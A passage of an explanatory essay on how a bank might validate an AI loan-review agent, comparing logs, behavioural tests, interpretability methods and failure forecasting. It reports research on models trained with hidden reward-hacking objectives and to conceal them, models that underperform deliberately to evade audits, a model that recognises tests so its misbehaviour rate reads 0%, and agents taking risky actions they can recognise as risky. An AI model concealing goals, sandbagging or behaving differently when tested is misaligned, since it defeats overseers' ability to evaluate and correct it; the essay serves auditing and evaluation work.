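A medical example is closer to underwriting. Lindsey and colleagues told a model about a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked it for another symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never used the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem instead. For another patient, who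 had signs of heart failure, the model suggested asking about chest pain, but the graph was inconclusive about whether the model had weighed one diagnosis against another.

An analyst could examine the bakery's file the same way, suppressing features for low reserves and then features for the neighbourhood. The result would apply to that file, and the analyst would have to repeat the work on other files to learn whether it was typical.

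### How much the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful examples, and they say even these captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If the same rate applied to the 72 disagreements in the invented trial, an analyst would learn something useful about roughly 18 of them. The number might be lower because loan files are much longer than the prompts in these examples.

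Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the replacement models matched the originals. Their best replacement for a small research model predicted the same next token 50% of the time. They chose prompts that the research model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead report reconstruction error, which was 21.7% for a replacement model with 30 million features, an average of 235 of them active on each token.

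For a single prompt, the corrections make the replacement model's output match the original's exactly, but the two models may still work differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change inside both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs predicted which features affect which others fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72.

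The graphs don't explain why the model's attention moves information from one place to another, and this gap matters more than these averages. In a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had internally marked option B as correct, but not how it knew that 1945 was correct. Much of what the validator wants to know about a loan agent may depend on attention, because the agent has to find the right rule in a long policy and match it to the right figure in a bank statement.

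The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. If a feature usually prompts the agent to refer difficult files to a senior underwriter, and something in the bakery's file suppresses that feature, the graph could omit the reason the agent didn't refer the file.

A validator choosing between logs and interpretability findings is therefore comparing two kinds of partial evidence. Nobody can yet give the bank the full mechanistic understanding that would make the choice easy. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that it is unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. A diagram of a network's internals can look more complete than it is, and the survey lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks.

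### Searching for a planted objective

One way to judge these methods is to hide a problem in a model and see whether auditors find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective. The model tried to get high ratings from *reward models*, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. For example, it added chocolate to recipes that didn't call for it. It had learned about these biases from invented documents, and further training taught it to conceal its objective.

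Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, as *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which did not find it, could only prompt the model, which is roughly the hypothetical bank's position.

Interpretability may not explain the difference, because the successful teams also had the training data, which contained descriptions of the biases. Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning and needs no access to activations, was a good alternative in this audit. A bank that could get either activations or training data from its provider, but not both, might learn more from searching the training data.

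Lindsey and colleagues examined the same model after its objective was known. They found a feature for the reward-model biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. When the same 100 prompts were given without the conversation format, the feature was active in only one. The model often ended a poem with an extra verse about writing the poem. Suppressing the bias-related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

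In the chocolate example, suppressing those features changed the model's suggested soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables, even though most of the influence towards chocolate came from elsewhere, according to the graph. This was probably because training had rewarded chocolate directly. Similarly, if an analyst reverses the bakery's "decline" by suppressing one feature, the validator can conclude that the feature contributed, but not that it was the main reason.

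To test more than a single model, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to stop the models from disclosing it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

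| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. Each uses another language model to write varied inputs, and without that model the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

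Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the hidden behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations. They lowered the rate by nearly four points on models with stronger training against confession.

The agent sometimes failed to use relevant evidence that its tools produced. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a stronger agent or an experienced human might use such evidence better. The behaviours were also artificially added to one base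 model, and faults that arise during ordinary training may be easier or harder to find.

Even so, the benchmark gives the bank a reason to do more outside testing before paying for internal analysis. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite another audit (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) in which outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The bank would also need a provider that allows these techniques, since a chat service may not let customers choose the model's opening words.

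### Google DeepMind's change of course

Researchers at Google DeepMind had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether these were useful in practice. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results of a test on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They trained detectors to identify harmful requests, including ones disguised by *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). They used 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 from different sources, with new jailbreaks, for testing.

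Linear probes, which use all the activations, were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed about half the gap. Probes also did worse when they used the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information that the probes use.

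The features did help the team discover that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A detector could have learned that difference instead of the intended one. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for misleading patterns and poor-quality data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

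Marks objected that the Google DeepMind team's test result doesn't show that the features are wrong, because even a perfect set of features might not produce a better detector. He also doubted that a linear probe counts as interpretability when people use it only to classify inputs and learn nothing from the pattern it detects. A member of the team replied that such a large gap still suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts, and that the team had changed its mind because of several failures, including this one.

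A validator can use a probe to flag a known problem with little computation, such as a loan officer's opinion influencing the agent, provided the bank has labelled examples. The probe doesn't explain how the agent makes its recommendations. Sparse autoencoders may be more useful for suggesting problems that nobody had thought to label. The validator can then test for those problems by changing the agent's inputs.

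In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published later that year, Google DeepMind's team announced a broader change. It had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would judge its work by results on measurable tasks. The team advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and to develop new ones only when those fail.

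*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Subtracting the pattern may alter other behaviour too, so 8% is not a reliable estimate for ordinary use, but the increase was enough to show that the 0% was misleading.

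This is the most persuasive practical case so far, and it applies to the bank's own tests. If the loan agent's model detects that a file with an edited postcode is a test, it may treat the postcode more carefully than in live work. Asking underwriters to pick out edited files helps, but a model may detect signs that people miss. An analyst with access to the activations could check whether the model processes test files differently and, if so, repeat the matched-pair test with that difference suppressed.

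### Checking traces with another model's activations

VERITAS (Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is a detector for unfaithful reasoning traces that uses a model's activations, translated into words. The translation relies on the Jacobian lens, which estimates how the activations at one layer affect what the model is likely to write later.

The researchers divided each trace into five parts and compared faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question. Activations from faithful traces matched words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" more strongly. A simple classifier then classified new traces as faithful or unfaithful, using the strength of these matches and how they changed through the trace and across the layers.

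Wang and colleagues report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the detector's accuracy on faithful traces and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing scores 0.5. VERITAS averaged about 0.74 across five sets of questions, while the best competing methods scored about 0.65. Its scores ranged from 0.62 on biomedical questions to 0.88 on questions with planted hints. Small language models that only read the traces did little better than chance, though a stronger model might have done better.

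As with METR's detector, most flags would be false if unfaithful traces were uncommon. If one trace in ten were unfaithful and the detector were right 74% of the time on both faithful and unfaithful traces, only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. The flags could help the validator choose which files to rerun, but a flag wouldn't justify rejecting a trace.

Wang and colleagues fed the question and finished trace into one of two small open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and read the activations there. The activations therefore often came from a different model than the one that wrote the trace. The bank could use this method without the provider's weights, as long as it received the full traces. But the result would describe how a different network responds to the agent's text. If the postcode influenced the agent without affecting what it wrote, the second network might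 have nothing to detect. Wang and colleagues say the output should serve as a diagnostic tool, not as the true explanation of a model's behaviour.

### When several explanations fit one network

Even if an analyst gave the bank a complete explanation of one decision and it passed every test, other explanations might pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for alternative explanations of networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

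There is more than one way to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. It could also check for "only the first" and "only the second", and accept either. The two procedures always give the same answer but have different intermediate results, so looking inside the network should show which one it uses.

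Méloux and colleagues applied the field's own standards to two approaches to explaining a network. In the first, researchers look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's answers, and then interpret it. In the second, they propose a procedure and look for activations that correspond to its intermediate results. If changing those activations always has the effect the procedure predicts, the explanation gets a perfect score. Both approaches produced several incompatible explanations with perfect scores. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit had several valid interpretations, and more than one procedure matched the network.

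This is the same underdetermination problem, even with access to the inside of the network. The example is extreme because "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so few tests could rule out an explanation. A language model allows far more tests, but it also has far more possible explanations, and nobody can check them all.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network will do or lets people control it. That seems right for much of a validator's work. The loan agent might compare the bakery's reserves with the eight weeks in the policy, or with those of typical businesses in the file's industry. If both explanations predict the same recommendation for every file the bank will receive, it hardly matters which is true. If they don't, the validator can look for a file where the predictions differ and run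 the agent on it. So the analyst should report which rival explanations the tests ruled out, as well as the one that passed.

The analyst's choices also affect the result. Ameisen and colleagues labelled and grouped features largely by hand, and found no automatic method that could produce all the groupings they needed. Even for addition, where they could plot a feature's response to all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, they found numerous mistakes in their original labels. For example, they had labelled the feature for "6 plus 9" as one for sums ending in 5. Mistakes are probably more common in labels like "risky business", which can't be checked against such a plot.

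Lindsey and colleagues reduced this problem by labeling and grouping features before measuring the effects of suppressing them. A bank could go further by having two analysts label the same features separately. It could also ask someone who hasn't seen the results to predict from the labels what suppressing each feature will do on a new set of files.

Supporters of interpretability can fairly reply that partial findings are useful. Marks argues that if interpretability is ever going to help, vague and approximate versions should help already. One well-tested finding that the neighbourhood influences recommendations would be enough for the bank to stop and investigate, even if 99% of the network remained unexplained. But because coverage is partial, an analyst who looks for a neighbourhood feature and doesn't find one has only weak evidence that the model ignores the neighbourhood. The model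 may represent it in a way that the method misses.

### When the provider keeps the weights

Without the weights, the hypothetical bank can't train probes on its provider's model, patch the model's activations or build attribution graphs for it. The bank could study an open model instead, but a finding about one network may not apply to another. Even an older version of the provider's model could work differently from the current one.

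The bank has much the same realistic options as when a provider withholds reasoning traces. It could build the agent on an open model and hire someone to analyse it, or it could specify tests for the provider or an outside auditor with access to the weights to run. The provider has an interest in a good result, so the bank should choose the test files and agree on the measurements in advance.

The validator needs enough detail to judge the work, whoever does it. A report that "the model contains no neighbourhood bias feature" would be nearly useless. A more useful report would give the model version, the number of the bank's files the analyst used, and how the analyst chose and tested the labels. It would compare the effect of suppressing the feature with that of suppressing a random pattern of the same size. It would also include the number of files the analyst tried and failed to explain,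 because a convincing account of five files is much weaker evidence if the analyst gave up on fifteen others.

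## Finding failure conditions before they occur

The hypothetical bank would most like to know which kinds of file the agent will get wrong, early enough to send them to a senior underwriter. That suggests judging logs, traces, behavioural tests and interpretability findings by whether anyone has used them to correctly predict the conditions in which a system would fail.

People have to name a failure condition before the failure occurs, because they can explain almost any failure afterwards. The description also has to be specific enough to be wrong. "The agent may struggle with unusual files" is true of every agent and doesn't help the bank decide where to send a file. "The agent will wrongly decline seasonal businesses whose bank statements cover only the slow months" could be false, and the bank can act on it if it is true.

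### Limits of a clean test record

Suppose the invented agent processes 3,000 files and never once confuses the applicant's accounts with those of another business. If the true rate of such mix-ups is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The validator wants the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

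*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By what statisticians call the *rule of three*, 3,000 runs without a mix-up put the upper bound on the mix-up rate at 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A large lender with 200,000 applications a year could therefore still have up to about 200 mix-ups annually. The invented bank, with 5,000 files a year, could have up to about five.

The bound holds only if next year's files resemble the tested ones and the runs are independent. If the validator reached 3,000 runs by running 1,000 files three times each, and mix-ups depend mostly on the file, the sample is closer to 1,000 and the bound rises to 0.3%. The bound also applies only to the average failure rate across all files. If only 40 of the 3,000 came from fishing businesses, and all 40 ran without a failure, the failure rate for that group could still be about 7%.

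The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained in 1993 why this kind of testing cannot establish very low failure rates. They were writing about software for uses such as flight control, where regulators may want fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 342,000 years.

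They also showed that a clean record alone is weak evidence of future reliability. If someone has no other evidence about a system and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is roughly *t*/(*t* + *s*). The chance that it will run for another *t* hours is therefore only about 50%. If we count files instead of hours, 3,000 clean runs give the large lender about a 1.5% chance of processing 200,000 applications without a mix-up (3,000/203,000).

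A loan agent doesn't have to be as reliable as flight-control software, so a bound of one in 1,000 may be good enough for many kinds of error. But the bound doesn't show which files the errors will affect. Action logs from live use add more runs and can reveal a pattern once some failures have occurred. If 30 of the 72 disagreements in the invented trial involved restaurants, the validator could predict problems with the next restaurant's file, but not with one from a kind of business the agent had never seen.

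### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A test that records only whether each run failed discards some information. One file might have a 1% chance of triggering a mix-up and another a one-in-a-million chance, but a single run of each will probably look the same. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate these chances and use them to forecast what will happen with many more queries. The method has four steps:

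1. For each query in a test set, estimate the probability *p* that it produces the unwanted behaviour.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of how rare such queries are.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in live use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Here is an invented example for the mix-ups:

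| How rare the file is | Chance that it triggers a mix-up | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |

A validator who ran 1,000 of these files once each would probably see no mix-ups, but a lender with 100,000 files should expect its worst file to produce a mix-up in about one of every eight runs.

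Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all sample sizes, it was that close in 72% of cases. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

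Jones and colleagues assume test queries and live queries come from the same source, and they did not study what happens when users change their behaviour. Their method would therefore fail in the fishing town example, just as the rule of three does.

The cost depends on what the provider reveals. Most of the experiments used the model's probabilities for a particular piece of text, which take little compute to calculate. Where the researchers had to sample whole responses, they collected at least 100 for each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in all. The bank would probably have to sample too, because an agent's mix-up may unfold over several steps. Measuring a 0.1% chance on one file takes thousands of runs, but the bank could save money by stopping early on files that show no sign of being among the worst.

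The forecast estimates how often a behaviour the validator has already named will occur, but not under what circumstances. The ten worst files are still worth reading. If eight of them belong to businesses that share an accountant, the validator has a candidate failure condition that a count of failures would have missed.

### Asking the agent what could go wrong

Asking the agent would take much less effort, but it would only test whether the agent can recognise a risk in a description, which is a different skill from avoiding that risk at work. A language model can readily list the kinds of loan file that might cause trouble, and the list will probably include seasonal businesses, even if the agent mishandles their files.

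Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured the gap between recognizing a risk and avoiding it. They ran agents in a simulated environment with tools for tasks such as email, banking and file management, and collected 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky. They made three tests from each run. In the first, a model read a short summary of what the agent did, such as deleting files from a full disk without checking whether they were important, and said whether this was risky. In the second, it judged the full record of the run. In the third, it took over just before the risky step and decided what to do next.

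Models passed the first test more than 98% of the time. They passed the second 78.2% of the time on average and the third only 13.3%, with individual models between 4.8% and 25.6% on the third. More capable models had no smaller a gap between spotting a risk in a record and avoiding it in action.

Every test case was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100% on the first two tests. The third test started from situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and a model passed only if another language model gave its next steps the top safety score. The 13.3% therefore doesn't estimate how often agents behave safely in ordinary work. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, are old, and current ones may do better.

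The main result still means that a validator can't treat the loan agent's statement that it must take care with seasonal businesses as evidence that it does. When Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the model review each proposed action, after turning the situation into a short summary, the average pass rate rose by 55.3 percentage points. The 328 cases can't show how often the reviewer would block a harmless action, which would matter to a bank that wants its loans processed.

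Explanations of individual decisions have a somewhat better record. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, they modestly helped readers predict a model's answers. A validator can similarly use the agent's list of risks and its traces as suggestions for what to test.

### Searching for failures

In *stress testing*, the validator picks conditions that seem likely to cause trouble and runs the agent in them. For the loan agent, these might be a file with two contradictory tax returns, a bank statement in another currency, or a credit bureau that doesn't reply. The tests require few resources, but they cover only the conditions the validator thinks of.

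A language model can help automate the search for failures. It writes many variants of a file, the agent processes them, and a checker scores how close each one came to causing a failure. The model then writes new variants of the files that came closest, and the cycle repeats. A language model can also suggest what to vary. In the matched-pair tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, one suggested varying the formality of an applicant's writing.

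Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find a failure so contrived that no customer would trigger it, or miss a common one because it varied the wrong thing. They also used their forecasts to choose between two models for writing the attacks, one cheap and one expensive. They chose the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% if they had always chosen the model that won more often. When the choice made a large difference, they were right 79% of the time.

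A search finds individual files on which the agent fails, and the validator then has to work out which condition causes the failure. Suppose the agent wrongly declines an ice cream shop whose statements run from November to February. The cause could be the season, the low balances, or something about ice cream. The validator writes down a guess that the season is responsible, then prepares two versions of a file for each of 50 other seasonal businesses. One version has statements from only the slow months, and the other has a full year of statements. If the agent wrongly declines 31 of the slow-month files and four of the full-year files, the validator has named a failure condition in advance and confirmed it without any knowledge of the network.

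The validator also has to decide how much a change in the agent's behaviour matters. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose a way to measure it that needs only ordinary access to a model. Merino and Garcia-Lorite work in risk modelling at a Spanish insurer and a Spanish bank. They run the same request many times, record how often each answer occurs, then change the request and measure how far the answers have shifted. One of their measures is the *total variation distance*:

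*D* = ½ × (|*p*₁ − *q*₁| + |*p*₂ − *q*₂| + …)

Each *p* is an answer's share before the change, and each *q* is its share afterwards. If a model answers "medium risk" 90% of the time and "high risk" 10%, and a new wording changes this to 60% and 40%, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no answer in common.

One of their experiments resembles the bank's work. A borrower earns €60,000 a year, pays €24,000 a year on debts and has missed no payments. The prompt includes the rules, under which debt payments between 30% and 50% of income mean medium risk. The borrower's share is 40%, so the right answer is "medium". They put the question to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, in five wordings, and ran each wording 100 times at each temperature setting.

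The wording made a large difference, and the mistake was always to answer "high". Asking the model to review the ratio before answering didn't fix the problem, and some attempts at clearer wording made it worse. With one wording, the model sometimes wrote "high risk", explained the calculation, and then corrected itself, so it was right every time if the experimenters counted its last answer. A bank whose software reads only the first line of the agent's output would have a failure that a person reading the whole text would not notice.

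In a second experiment, they told the model that the user disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon* and asked it for the best music album. When they stated the dislike in an earlier message, the model still recommended that album in 4% of runs at the higher temperatures. When they put the dislike and the question in one message, it never did in 300 runs, though by the rule of three the true rate could still be up to 1%. The bank may therefore find that the agent follows a policy rule more reliably when it appears in one part of its instructions than in another.

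Garcia-Lorite and Merino acknowledge that rare answers may not appear in the sample. When they increased one test from 50 runs to 300, the number of different answers rose from seven to eleven. They also accept that nobody can think of every relevant change before launch. Their framework measures how the model responds to the changes someone has chosen, so it can confirm a suspected failure condition, but the validator has to think of that condition first.

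### The sums a small network gets wrong

Someone who understood a network might not need to guess when it will fail. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) analyzes the standard example, a single-layer network that adds five-digit numbers. The network writes the answer from left to right, so it has to produce the leading digit before any of the others.

According to the paper, the network works out each digit of the answer from three columns. It adds the two digits in the column itself and checks whether the next column to the right produces a carry or adds up to exactly 9. It also checks whether the column after that produces a carry, because a carry coming into a 9 makes it a 10, which passes the carry on.

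This works for 45 + 55. The tens add up to 9 and the units produce a carry, so the network writes 1 as the hundreds digit. It fails for 445 + 555, which is 1,000. To find the thousands digit, the network uses only the hundreds and tens, which each add up to 9 and produce no carry on their own. The carry starts in the units, one column too far to the right, so the network writes 0. It should fail whenever a carry has to pass through two or more neighbouring columns that each add up to 9.

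Quirke and Barez tested such sums and found that the network did badly on them. The bank would want this kind of result because the description shows when and why the network fails, and it applies to sums nobody has tried.

It is less clear that the analysis of the network was necessary. The researchers had sorted the training examples by the kind of carry involved before they worked out the algorithm, and the network's errors during training were already erratic on the long carries. Anyone who has taught addition could have suggested the same sums. These sums are also not very rare. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9 and 45 produce a carry, so the probability of the pattern in any three adjacent columns is 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.45%. Five-digit numbers have three such sets of columns, which raises the probability to 1.35%. An ordinary test of 3,000 random sums would include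 about 40 of them, and a person looking through the mistakes might well spot what they had in common.

The explanation was more useful for fixing the problem. In a follow-up paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report that giving the model more sums with long carries made it learn faster but did not lower its final error. A larger model with two layers and three attention heads per layer did lower it, which makes sense if the original network could not pass a carry far enough. They then trained 46 models, 29 of which made fewer than ten mistakes in a million sums.

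The two papers disagree about which wrong answer the network gives for 555 + 446 (the correct answer is 1,001). The algorithm in the first paper gives 0001, but the follow-up reports that the one-layer model answers 0901. Both correctly identify the sum as one the network gets wrong, so a validator could have used either paper to decide which sums to check by hand.

All these networks are tiny. The follow-up's models have about 10 million parameters and take up to an hour to train on one graphics processor. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that the findings carry over to large language models, and Lindsey and colleagues showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by a different method.

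### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

A proof can cover every input, including those a test doesn't sample. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small networks to prove a lower bound on the networks' accuracy.

Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove how well a network performs by checking them all, but this would be impractical for a network with more inputs. A shorter proof needs some knowledge of how the network works. These networks give a number about 3.4 times as much attention for each increase of 1 in its value, then copy the number they attend to. If a network gets the hardest combinations right, this structure guarantees that it also gets many easier ones right,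 so the proof can skip them.

The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. The table gives averages over 151 networks, whose true accuracy was 99.9%.

| How the proof works | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | About 140 trillion |
| Use the network's overall structure | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | About 2 million |

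The networks are the same in each row, so the guaranteed accuracy falls because of gaps in the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations. A more faithful explanation allows a higher guaranteed accuracy from a proof of the same length, so a plausible explanation that misses part of the mechanism will score poorly.

According to Gross and colleagues, the main obstacle to going further is the errors caused by parts of a network that nobody understands. These errors are usually small and mostly don't build up, but a proof can't rely on that. If it has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way, its guarantee soon drops to almost nothing. Large language models have dozens of layers, and this happened in a network with one.

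A guarantee of 95.3% also doesn't show which inputs make up the other 4.7%, and the network may get most of them right. The explanation is more helpful because it shows that the copying step is unreliable for numbers below about 7. The inputs to check first are therefore those in which all four numbers are that small, roughly one in 10,000. A random test of 3,000 inputs would probably include none of them.

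Even if the loan agent's network were small, a proof about its performance would be difficult because someone would have to define the correct recommendation for every possible file and say how likely each file is. The correct answer is easy to define when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but underwriters disagree about loans to bakeries.

### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar data

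A more modest aim is to predict how a network will behave on a new kind of input, without explaining everything it does. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 270 small networks trained to judge strings of brackets. In the training data, every acceptable string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, like "(())". Every unacceptable string broke both rules. A network could judge all of these strings correctly by counting brackets or by checking the nesting, and nobody could tell which from its answers on them.

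The two rules disagree about strings like ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but isn't properly nested. Before looking at such strings, the researchers examined the networks' attention on familiar ones. In some networks, part of the attention mechanism consistently distinguished places where the nesting was broken from places where it wasn't. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. A similar method worked for 79 small language models that learned to turn English statements into questions.

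When the researchers disabled these attention patterns, networks with one type became worse at the nesting rule, but networks with the other, more common type became better at it. The more common pattern was therefore interfering with the rule rather than carrying it out, even though it was a reliable sign of the rule.

Disabling the attention patterns lowered the networks' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were only weakly related. So if an analyst suppresses a feature in the loan agent and nothing changes on 200 ordinary files, the feature could still matter in the fishing town.

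Some networks also judged the new strings only by whether the first bracket was an opening one, a shortcut they never relied on with familiar strings. The researchers had not anticipated this and discovered it by running the new strings.

The method also needs many networks whose behaviour is already known, to learn which patterns go with which rule. The bank has only one agent. The provider could train several small versions of its model, but hardly 270 large ones. Li and colleagues also expect the analysis to be harder in larger models and in tasks where nobody knows the candidate rules.

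Two other studies used models closer to those a bank would use. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether a language model's individual answers would be correct on tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar inputs, the best predictions came from internal features that help cause the model's answer. The seemingly conflicting bracket experiment predicted something different. Li and colleagues compared many networks to find out which rule each had learned, while Huang and colleagues looked for signs that a model was going wrong on a particular input. A bank could use such signs to send doubtful loan files to an underwriter, even if no one could describe what those files had in common.

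The clearest successful prediction of a failure in a commercial model involves a very narrow skill. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to decide where to break a line. From the model's attention patterns, the researchers predicted that certain character sequences would disrupt the count. They then inserted those sequences into text, and the count went wrong. Predicting even this minor failure, a misplaced line break, took a specialist team with full access to the model.

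*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability should aim for results like this one, with claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict failures. The paper judges four common families of methods by these standards and finds that none meets all three. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, get "maybe" for prediction and fail on reproducibility. In one case it cites, a feature that controlled a model's refusals in conversations did not control them in ordinary web text.

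They also give attention patterns an unqualified "no" for prediction, which is hard to reconcile with the bracket experiment. That rating may be fair for the usual practice of interpreting a single network's attention, but Li and colleagues had hundreds of networks on which to test their interpretation.

### Comparing the predictions

| Method | What it predicted | Systems tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
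| Clean test record | An upper limit on the failure rate | Any | Thousands of runs |
| Rare-behaviour forecasts (Jones and colleagues) | How likely the worst query is to trigger a known behaviour | Claude models from 2024 | Token probabilities, or a million or more responses |
| Questions about risk (Tang and colleagues) | Little, since models took risks they could recognise | Large models from 2023 to early 2025 | A few model calls per case |
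| Repeated runs with changed wording (Garcia-Lorite and Merino) | No advance prediction, but it measured shifts in answers | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50 to 300 runs per wording |
| Working out the algorithm (Quirke and Barez) | Sums with long carries | One-layer network | Expert analysis of the whole network |
| Compact proofs (Gross and colleagues) | A lower limit on accuracy | One-layer networks | Expert analysis, then little computing |
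| Attention patterns (Li and colleagues) | Which of two rules a network follows | 349 small networks | Training all of them |
| Attention patterns (Gurnee and colleagues) | Character sequences that disrupt counting | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Specialist team with full access |

The methods that work on any model mostly give rates. The methods that derived specific conditions for failure from a network's internals have done so only for very small networks or very narrow skills. None of these studies used an account of a large model's internals to identify when an agent would fail at a job like reviewing loans. Mechanistic understanding could do this in principle, as the addition network illustrates, but it isn't available to the bank today.

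Behavioural search can already find failure conditions for a large model, provided someone checks them on new files, as with the seasonal businesses. It works best when it starts from good suggestions, which can come from any source, such as a cluster of disagreements in the log, an odd phrase in a trace, the ten files with the highest risk, an underwriter's hunch, or a feature an analyst noticed.

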